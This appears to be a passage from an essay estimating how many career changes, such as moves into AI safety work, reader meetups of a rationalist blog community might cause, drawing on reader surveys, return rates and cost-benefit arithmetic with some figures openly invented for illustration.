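The best comparison would probably be between attendees and readers who know of no meetup or can't get to one, leaving out the 30.7% who don't want to attend. These two groups may be about equally interested. If attendees were more likely to identify as effective altruists, the meetups might be part of the reason, while no difference would be evidence against a large effect. But people without a meetup nearby may also live further from effective altruist groups and suitable jobs, so the comparison would still not be entirely fair.

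The 2017 survey offers a way to measure selection. Alexander asked readers about their concern over superintelligent AI and their membership of various communities, and he collected information for that spring's meetups before they took place. If the public file includes enough of that information, it could show whether readers who wanted a meetup were already more worried about AI than those who didn't. A large gap would mean that many attendees already had concerns that someone reading a later survey might attribute to the meetups.

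LessWrong's census covers a smaller and more committed group. In 2024, 35% of respondents had been to a LessWrong meetup, including 16% who went regularly. About 13% had found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community, and another 6% weren't sure or thought it was one of several factors. Contacts in these circles can evidently lead to work, but the question covered jobs of every kind and included contacts made through the website. The published results also don't separate meetup attendees from other respondents.

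The census results compare the accuracy of people's predictions, including whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024. The 12 regular meetup attendees among the 80 people analyzed predicted about as accurately as the whole group. Twelve people are too few to show much, and forecasting accuracy doesn't measure whether people changed careers.

### How many people came back

The highest return rate that organisers recorded in 2017 was 17%. At that rate, about 58 of the 339 people who joined mailing lists in 2019 would have returned. This estimate combines figures from different years, and the 339 is an incomplete count because, according to Slate Star Codex, most organisers had no mailing list or didn't report sign-ups.

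The return rate may be much higher over a longer period. In the 2025 reader survey, 60% of those who had ever attended had been more than once. At that rate, about 205 out of 339 people would return. This is probably too optimistic, because regulars are more likely than one-time visitors to take the survey. About 18% of those who had attended called themselves regulars, close to the Los Angeles organiser's estimate of 15% to 20% for new members.

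Going back to a meetup matters because a first meeting is often shallow. One commenter on Slate Star Codex doubted that a gathering of mostly strangers could be anything else, and thought the best conversations were between friends who had already talked for many hours. Even so, a single small meetup can make a strong impression. A reader who had attended a three-person meetup in Europe and the San Francisco one much preferred the smaller one.

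### How many career changes would justify the effort

If one in 50 of those 58 returning people changed careers, and half of those would have done so anyway (both figures are invented), the 2019 round would have caused about 0.6 career changes, or about two with 205 returning people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of the meetups and the value of each career.

The worldwide meetups cost less than $200,000 a year, excluding the hosts' time. If each of two yearly rounds has 194 hosts who each spend ten hours on a meetup, and their time is worth $50 an hour, that adds $194,000, bringing the total to less than $400,000. Some reader groups meet every week, but their regulars would presumably do that even if no one were recruited.

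One rough guide to the value of a career is the $150,000 donation that Open Philanthropy's advisers weighed against losing a person from the field when they chose people for the 2020 survey. At that value, three additional careers a year would cover the cost. If half the people who changed careers after a meetup would have done so anyway, about six people a year would have to change careers.

The advisers were choosing unusually promising people, so an average recruit may be worth much less. If each recruit were worth $30,000, the meetups would have to cause about 14 career changes a year to justify their cost. They would need to cause more if recruits took jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled, or if recruiting drove away people who came for company. The calculation also leaves out the friendships people make, which would lower the number and might justify the cost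 on their own.

Three careers a year is a low threshold for meetups on this scale. If two rounds drew between 5,200 and 7,000 visits, as the earlier attendance estimate implies, about one visit in 2,000 would have to lead to a career change that wouldn't have happened otherwise, which a recruiter could reasonably think likely.

Reader surveys would almost certainly miss an effect that rare. In the 2025 survey, 1,373 people said they had attended a meetup. If each had been to five (an invented figure), one career change per 2,000 visits would mean only three or four career changes among them. Researchers could more efficiently ask people who already work in AI safety whether they had been to a meetup before their first application, whom they met there, and what they had been planning to do until then.
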